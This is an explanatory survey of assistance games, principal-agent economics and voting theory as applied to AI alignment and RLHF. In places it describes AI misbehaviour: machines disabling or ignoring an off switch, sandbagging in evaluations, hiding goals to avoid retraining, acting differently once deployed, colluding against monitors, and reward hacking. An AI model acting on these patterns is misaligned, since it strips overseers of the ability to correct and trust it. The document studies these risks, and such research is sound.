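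A faulty machine takes the risky action regardless of her orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the fault coincides with a true value of −50, which loses her 2.5 on average. She can never gain more than 2, so she expects to lose whatever she orders. An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, since it calculates that shutting down would forgo 54.

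The worked example concerns an error in the reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong prior, the machine's starting belief about what the person wants, would cause the same problem. In the off-switch game, a machine might start out certain that the action is worth +10. It would gain nothing by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, and would prefer to act if it expected her to make any. No evidence could change this belief, because the machine would treat every press of the switch as an error.

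One response is to have the machine test its model of the person. In a scheme that Carey discusses, the machine obeys the person for a trial period, then defers permanently if it has predicted their orders badly. Carey objects that the machine might represent two different actions as one. It would then predict the orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. If it could not distinguish shutting down from another action, it would ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

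Another response is to make the machine uncertain about more things, including its own reward function. Carey argues that it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. He recommends a small, separately verified module that shuts the machine down even when the rest of its code is faulty. In his example, the person orders the safe action and switches off any machine that disobeys, and hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order raises her expected payoff to 0.9. The module works only if the machine cannot avoid the situation in which the switch operates, so the machine must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module.

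Carey thought such a design could be described within the same framework, so his argument does not refute assistance games. But it does mean that uncertainty cannot replace an off switch that works without the machine's agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the machine's model for future work.

### What if the machine has learned enough?

Another objection is that a machine that keeps learning about a person will eventually have no reason to defer to her. The table above supports this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to defer falls to zero as the machine's uncertainty disappears. This does little harm if the machine has learned correctly, because it stops deferring only when its own judgement is more reliable than hers. The danger is a machine that is confident but wrong, and in that case the objection is much the same as Carey's.

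Even a machine that knows exactly what a person wants may not know something about the world that she knows, and that gap can make its plan disastrous. Designers can therefore preserve the machine's reason to defer to her by making it account for what it may not know about the world as well as about her wishes.

In the original game, the machine can learn more only from the person's decision, but a machine might also have other sources of information. If it could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide, this would be worth 6 with the numbers used above, while deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time would be worth 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch.

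### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person has all the information that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what running it is worth to both players.

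| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, she learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers on modern code. When it asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

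The assistant would solve the problem by telling her which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed. When it can report only part of what it has observed, allowing it one more possible message can change its best strategy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

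Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the assistant's best strategy is to run one kind of code without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

The game gives her a higher payoff in each case where the assistant acts alone. But she often cannot tell whether a machine is bypassing her for her own good or because it has the wrong goal. To guard against a wrong goal, a developer may have to require the machine to ask anyway and accept a lower payoff.

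### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Studies before *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. That paper presented a faster method and tried it on a cooking task, but described the field as "still far" from dealing with the real world.

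Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero*. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

A standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, failed at this. The assistant had to learn both what the person was building and how to help, and its reward also depended on what the person did. Early in training, it placed most blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions worked slightly better, but the researchers warned that this could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting.

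The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a system that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose a good one. In tests with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm.

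#### Simulated people

Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight simulations. Those that aimed only for the highest reward predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, while pure imitations of the recordings built too slowly. A simulation that combined imitation with planning came closest overall. After ten minutes, it had completed 75% of a house on average, and real people had completed 80%.

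The researchers compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in two more familiar ways. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action, much as a coding assistant completes a line of code. The fine-tuned assistant then learned to imitate an expert human helper, as chatbots do in the first stage of RLHF.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house completed |
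|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | 90.0% |
| Pretrained | 2.3% | 240 | 89.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 2.9% | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 92.6% |

#### Real people

In a study, sixteen people did a practice round and then each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced Minecraft player who could not see the plan either. The participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated helpfulness at 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

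Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The theory predicts this, since a correction is evidence about the goal.

The study is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant in a fairly complex task. It does not show that the approach is better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues had no full RLHF baseline. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The fine-tuned assistant also had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, so more data might have narrowed the gap.

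The study also did not test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The assistant had not seen these houses in training, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so its expectations about what people build were roughly right. Carey's objection instead concerns a machine whose reward function or starting beliefs are wrong because its designers made a mistake.

### Language models that ask what the user means

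Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how developers could train a chatbot in this way. The moves would be messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, given the task description, would score the result at the end of the conversation. In RLHF, raters usually compare single replies, so a chatbot gains little by asking a question first. An assistance game would reward questions that led to a better result later. The chatbot would also gain less by fooling the user, because the score would not depend on the user's opinion.

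Several recent papers train language models in settings with much of this structure. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a simulated user is given the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, and the assistant can ask which meaning is intended or answer for several. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also uses simulated users, because training with real people would take too much of their time.

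*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with different simulated users. Every trained version did better than the original model on a benchmark that checks answers against lists of requirements. Rewards directly from the simulated user worked better than rewards from a separate judge. However, a reward based on the user's reaction is closer to RLHF than to an assistance game, in which the reward depends on whether the user gets what she wants.

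Simulated users also have weaknesses that a model can exploit. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded an assistant for drawing out information about a hidden task. The simulated user revealed the next part of the task even when the assistant only made a vague request for more details. The assistant soon learned to ask little else, which failed in more complex cases that needed precise questions. The researchers had to train it with a stricter simulated user. A reward for completing the task might have discouraged the habit, but the assistant would still have been learning to handle the quirks of a simulation.

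In the theory of assistance games, the machine has the right goal by definition and lacks only information about what that goal involves. Training a language model in an assistance game rewards it for serving the user, but does not guarantee that it adopts this as its goal. UK AISI's game-theory agenda does not mention assistance games, and much of it concerns machines whose goals may differ from those of the people they work for. One of its questions is how people could safely use a model they already know to be misaligned.

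## Economics: incentives, disclosure and commitment

An assistance game gives the person and the machine the same payoff, but economists more often study people who want different things. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates work to an agent who has their own goals and usually knows more about the work. A homeowner whose new kitchen is late can't tell whether the builder found hidden damp or took on another job. The usual remedy is to design the agent's pay so that doing the job well is also in the agent's interest.

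### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would set the agent's pay for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have known for decades that people can rarely write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. In one of its examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

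| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering a more detailed reward costs too much |
| A court could not verify what matters | Nobody knows how to make a system learn what matters |
| The parties expect to renegotiate later | Designers expect to revise the reward later |

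Gaps in human contracts do less harm than gaps in reward functions because law and custom fill them. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase now stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward function contains only the contract's terms has no reason to avoid the vase.

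Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to consult outside norms as people do. They advise against building in a fixed set of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. For example, people would accept an AI system breaking a vase while moving boxes if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. Language models have made part of this task easier since 2018, because they learn a good deal about such norms from human writing. But a model may correctly predict that people would object to an action and still take it if training rewarded that action.

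Economists sometimes recommend selling the business to the agent, who then keeps the profits and so has every reason to run it well. For an AI system, this would mean giving it the full human goal as its reward, which designers could not do in the first place. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which the reward for a system that tags photos on a social network could also depend on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity.

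### Rewarding what is easy to measure

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when agents divide their effort between several tasks, a strong reward for one task can draw effort away from others that are not measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the pupils better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to driverless cars. Speed is easier to measure than how well a car accommodates other drivers, so designers may need to reward it less strongly than they could.

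Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a formal version for AI. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four compete for users' limited attention, so the squares of their values can add up to at most 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure and reward only the other two. If the system starts out with high diversity and well-being, it might develop like this:

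| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first, then does enough harm to outweigh it, while the rewarded total rises throughout. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model followed a similar path when it trained without a critic, although the cause was a judge's mistakes rather than a missing goal.

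The general theorem says that a fixed reward that omits something people value will eventually push total value below any given level, under these conditions:

- People want more of every attribute, but limited resources mean that raising one indefinitely requires lowering another indefinitely.
- For any level of value, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
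- An omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table it stops at zero, which limits the loss.
- The system keeps optimising until it gets as much reward as possible, or increases the reward without limit.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the second condition, because each further gain in revenue is worth less than the well-being lost to achieve it. The theorem does not determine when the decline begins. A developer who stops before then may get only the benefit, but has to know when to stop.

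One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the system hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in a suitable reward is then a real gain, but nobody knows how to make a system avoid affecting a large, unlisted set of things. Another is for people to revise the reward regularly to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from revising its goal. If it might waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees no loss.

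### An adviser that chooses what to reveal

An AI system can also do harm through its advice. Information design is the branch of economics that studies what one party should reveal to influence another's decision. In the best-known model, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, a prosecutor decides what a judge will learn about a defendant. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that recommends plans to a human reviewer.

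Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are good. The reviewer approves a plan if it is at least 50% likely to be good, and the AI wants as many approvals as possible. She approves none if the AI says nothing, and 30 if it is honest about which plans are good. But the AI can get more approvals by endorsing all 30 good plans and 30 of the 70 bad ones. An endorsed plan is then exactly 50% likely to be good, so she approves all 60.

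The AI's advice is worthless to the reviewer, even though she knows how it chooses its endorsements and so has not been fooled. If a good plan gains her 1 and a bad one loses her 1, the 60 approvals add up to 0, the same as if she had rejected every plan. Honest advice would have gained her 30.

She can get better advice by committing to a stricter standard. If she approves only plans that are at least 90% likely to be good, the AI's best response is to endorse the 30 good plans and about 3 bad ones, which leaves her with about 27. She has to keep to this standard even when the AI offers plans that are 80% likely to be good, which she would like to approve.

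The model also assumes that the AI keeps to its rule. Otherwise the AI would have an incentive to endorse the remaining bad plans too, its endorsement would carry no information, and the reviewer would approve nothing. People find it hard to make such a commitment credible. A deployed AI comes closer, because the same weights assess thousands of plans and the reviewer can check how many of the endorsed ones turned out well. But this requires her to eventually find out which plans were good, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where people may never find out. UK AISI also wants to know how far the model's conclusions depend on assuming that the players are perfectly rational and that only one question is at stake.

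### Contracts when the agent's options are unknown

Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Gabriel Carroll's 2015 work on robust contracts deals with a similar problem, in which a principal knows some of the agent's options, suspects there are others, and wants the contract with the best guaranteed result. Carroll proved that a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, is optimal.

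Suppose the agent can produce 100 at a personal cost of 16, and the principal offers 40% of output. This option is worth 40 − 16 = 24 to the agent, who will choose an unknown option only if it is worth at least as much. Since the agent gets 40% of output, the unknown option must produce at least 60 on average, so the principal keeps at least 36, which is the most that any contract can guarantee.

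UK AISI points out that the result assumes the agent has no option, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent finds a gamble with a 10% chance of producing 1,000 and a 90% chance of losing 10,000. The agent gets 40% of any gain but cannot pay for losses, so it takes the gamble and earns 40 on average, while the principal loses 8,940 on average.

An AI system likewise has no savings from which to pay damages. UK AISI does not want to assume that severe harm is impossible, and has asked economists which mechanism is best when reducing the chance of harm also makes the model less useful. Giving the agent a share of output is not enough alone, because it gives the agent no reason to avoid losses it does not bear.

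### Programs that read each other's code

People often rely on courts to enforce their agreements. Programs might manage without courts by showing each other their code. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs used by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
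|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You −1, other 3 |
| You defect | You 3, other −1 | 0 each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect and get 0. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that reads the other's program before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

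CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by a single character, even if the two behave identically. A more flexible program, DupocBot, looks for a proof of limited length that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem, which is, roughly, that if we can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then we can prove the statement itself.

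Analysing ordinary code is much harder. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament that gave programs one another's code, the top three did not use it and played at random.

Alignment researchers may want to prevent AI systems from cooperating with one another. Two debaters who cooperate, for example, are colluding against the judge. Duclaux and colleagues set eight simple programs against one another and let the more successful ones spread. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In further experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Developers might therefore hinder collusion by limiting what AI systems know about one another. However, the experiments used short formal programs, and the results depend on which ones the researchers included.

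#### Tests with language models

Language models can analyze code that the programs of 2013 could not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly up to 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers had scrambled the names in the code.

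Cooperation can survive some misreading. With the payoffs above, two conditional cooperators who each misread the other 12% of the time would still earn 1.76 on average, while a defector who passed for a cooperator 12% of the time would earn only 0.36. Code written to deceive its reader is a greater danger, and the benchmark included none.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other, and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon stopped writing programs that analysed the opponent's code and settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Populations of agents were stable whether they were told to cooperate without deception or told to deceive. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both kinds of population.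 These were repeated games, in which players can punish defection later, so they do not test Tennenholtz's claim about a single round.

Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English, which a language model read and applied. One player could share a sum or keep it all after reading the other's strategy. Strategies that shared only with cooperative players did better than those that always shared or always kept the money. Sharing cost a player only about a fifth of what they gained when another player shared with them.

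Binding agreements also seem to help. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models from six families in four social dilemmas. All of them defected when nothing supported cooperation, and contracts and mediation worked best, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). By contrast, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models easily break public promises when it is in their interest, so a model's stated intention to cooperate is weak evidence of what it will do.

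### How an AI system differs from an employee

In most contract theory, an employer takes a worker's wishes as given, but a developer can try to change an AI system's goals by training it. This may give the system a reason to hide its goals. A human adviser who endorses bad plans risks losing the reviewer's trust, but an AI adviser also risks being retrained, and UK AISI notes that a system aware of this may want to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise warn that a system might withhold information to keep designers from rewriting its reward.

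A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model. Identical copies meet CliqueBot's condition, and they may cooperate without reading any code if they expect to reason alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling a model how similar its opponent was could lead it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though this became much harder with more than two players. Developers who use one model to monitor another therefore need to know how different the two must be. UK AISI lists this as an open question.

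Developers can make an AI system forget, too. Suppose a company tests a model 99 times and then deploys it. A model that remembers the tests could behave well in all 99 and then misbehave once deployed, but one that starts afresh each time cannot keep track of how many tests it has taken. Memory may also affect how models treat each other. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language models become less inclined to cooperate in repeated games when they can recall more of the past.

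### The Bergemann and Morris project

UK AISI's Alignment Project funds Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues to adapt economic theory to these differences. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two strands of work, one on how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time and the other on "memory design", the choice of what a system remembers or forgets.

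*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper from the project, considers a designer who knows neither a model's preferences nor its abilities. Its central assumption is that a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one. This is reasonable for most tests, though a model that was trained on the answers may appear more capable than it is. The paper's five applications do not include memory design.

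One application concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. Suppose a model orders supplies, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. The model is biased towards overspending by a fixed amount, and large errors are disproportionately worse than small ones. The designer tests how large an order the model can handle and then sets a spending limit.

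| Case | Largest order the model can handle | Overspending it wants | Best limit if the designer knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler models are worse aligned | £80 | £22 | £78 |
| | £100 | £30 | £70 |
| Abler models are better aligned | £80 | £18 | £80 |
| | £100 | £10 | £90 |

If more capable models are worse aligned, the £100 model gains by pretending to be the £80 model, because its limit rises from £70 to £78. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can then do no better than set one limit for all models, which makes the evaluation useless. If more capable models are better aligned, the £100 model gains nothing by hiding its ability and the £80 model cannot fake greater ability, so the designer does as well as if she knew everything. The value of an evaluation therefore depends on how alignment changes with capability, which developers do not know in advance.

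Another application compares making a model better aligned on average with making its bias easier to predict. When the designer sets the best limit on the model's freedom, progress on either makes progress on the other more valuable, because a better-aligned model gets more freedom and the designer then gains more from knowing its remaining bias.

Some of the paper's strongest results assume that the designer can give unlimited rewards without giving anything up. If several AI systems hold different beliefs about one another, the designer can reward each for reporting accurately on the others, then add a further reward that offsets its private preferences. In theory, this can produce any outcome the designer wants. Bergemann and colleagues present this result as a benchmark, and it requires each system to weigh the offered reward against its own aims. Training rewards may not work this way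 for a deployed language model, because nobody knows exactly what preferences it has after training.

The paper also describes a set of reward schedules for a weak monitor to choose from when overseeing a stronger model. Even if the monitor has an unknown bias, its best choice leads the stronger model to do what the person wants. But the monitor has to identify the stronger model's bias, for example by reading its reasoning, so the scheme fails if the stronger model can hide its bias there.

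## Voting theory: combining the preferences of many people

The economic models above mostly have one principal who knows what she wants. A chatbot's developer has many users who want different things, and the raters who help train the chatbot also disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, is about combining such preferences into one decision. It applies to RLHF because a developer who fits a single reward model to many raters' judgments is already using a voting rule.

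### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the rule as the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. A Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if there is enough data, raters compare all pairs equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

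Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Average points | Average share of comparisons won | Score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. It predicts that 58% will choose B over A, when only 40% do. Three scores cannot reproduce all three pairwise results exactly, so the fitting procedure matches each answer's average win rate instead. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, so its average is 70%, both in the data and in the model's predictions. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by average win rate, which is the Borda order.

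B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring compromises over answers that a narrow majority supports. Critics complain that the method favours bland answers.

Small decisions about the data can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's preference between each pair of answers. In the example, A then wins both its contests and gets the highest score. This method amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

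Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the winner. If the language model also generates a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below A, the average points become 2.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so A wins even though the raters' opinions of A, B and C have not changed. In 2025 Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Their method requires somebody to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

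Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the averages become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and those raters get their first choice.

The preferences being combined can also come from raters given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. Estimating a range of scores for each answer and judging it by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The experiment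 did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that some reasonable demands on a voting rule conflict. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
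- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

A reward model that ranks answers for a whole population must therefore violate at least one of them. The Borda count violates the third. In the example, A beats B by 60% to 40% when they are the only options, but adding C makes B the winner, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B.

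The theorem's conditions can fail in ways that help a developer. If answers range from cautious to bold and each rater prefers answers closer to a personal ideal, majority rule gives a consistent ranking. If developers could measure how much each person values each answer on a common scale, they could compare averages, which use more information than rankings contain. When an answer affects only the user who asked for it, a chatbot can give different users different answers without ranking them for everyone. The theorem does not show that alignment is impossible or that all voting rules are equally good, and it does not address whether raters are well informed.

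Developers still have to choose a rule for combining preferences when one policy must apply to everybody. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. The theory does not transfer directly because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast number of answers and changes while developers collect the data.

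### When every rater agrees and the model does not

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it cannot give each answer an independent score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied what this does to the voting rule. In their model, each answer has a list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. They tested two axioms, the social choice term for properties that a rule ought to have:

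- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some set of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking.

Every standard voting rule satisfies the first axiom when it can rank the options freely. Ge and colleagues proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or with a broad class of similar penalties, can violate both axioms. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons. If two answers have almost the same features, reversing their order adds little to the total penalty, so the fit may reverse them to match other comparisons more closely, even if all the raters agree on the order of those two.

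Some rules that use only the majority's verdicts satisfy pairwise majority consistency, but none can satisfy Pareto optimality when the reward is a weighted sum. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms by adding unanimous preferences as constraints to a version of the Copeland rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry method, on both artificial and real preference data.

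The proof shows that violations can happen, but not how often they do. Developers often also train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work found that unanimity can fail in some richer models too. Such an error would be easy to notice when raters nearly all agree, so developers could look for it in their own data.

### How much satisfaction a comparison hides

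A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for each of the 20% of users it helps and −1 for each of the others, because it wastes their time. Its average value is 1.2 per user, but 80% of users vote against it.

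*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad such losses can get. It defines distortion as the highest average utility that any model could give users, divided by the average utility that the trained model gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 4 means that users may get only a quarter of what was possible. The paper assumes that each user's utility from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer's score in that model is its utility multiplied by β, which sets how strongly choices depend on utility. With β equal to 5, a user chooses an answer that is better by 0.1 about 62% of the time, and one that is better by 1 more than 99% of the time.

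Some distortion is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose one user in five values answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. If β is 5, users split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers, so no method can reliably pick out A from their comparisons. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 average of every other answer.

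| Method | Distortion if training may change the model freely | Distortion if training must keep the model close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 (2.5 when β is 5) | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | At most about β²/4 (6.4 when β is 5), and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 (2.5 when β is 5) | About β/2 |

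The last column matters because developers normally penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. The exponential result requires a mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the model is likely to give. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, which the model almost never produces. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how they do against C, so the model may choose the wrong one of the two. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether RLHF can do this badly when raters compare the model's own typical answers. Their figures are also worst cases for a single prompt, so they do not measure how much satisfaction users of existing chatbots lose.

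### Training as a game between two models

The other method in the table is Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed in a paper of that name. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. A preference model can represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

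Two language models play a game. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Training aims for the equilibrium, which is a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, whatever model it plays against. Voting theorists had already studied this solution under the name "maximal lotteries".

Suppose 34% of raters rank A over B over C, 33% rank B over C over A, and 33% rank C over A over B. The Borda averages are 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, so RLHF gives A the highest score, and enough training would make the model choose A nearly every time. If the first group shrank slightly, another answer could replace A. At the game's equilibrium, the model gives each answer about a third of the time, and a small change in the mix of raters changes these shares only slightly.

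Nash learning does not always protect minorities. In the earlier 60–40 example, a majority prefers A to each alternative, so the equilibrium is to give A every time, even though 40% of raters rank it last. RLHF would have chosen the compromise. Nash learning's low distortion is a guarantee about the average user, so a developer who cares more about the worst-off users might prefer the Borda count here.

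Munos and colleagues approximate the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD:

1. The model in training writes an answer.
2. An opponent, which is a blend of the current model and the original one, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer the first answer.
4. Training uses this probability as the reward, less a penalty for moving away from the original model.

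Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising online posts, using a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. It preferred the best version of Nash-MD to an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The other versions ranged from 28.4% to 56.1%, depending on how much of the original model they blended into the opponent. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show that their method is superior, because the two approaches learned from different kinds of model.

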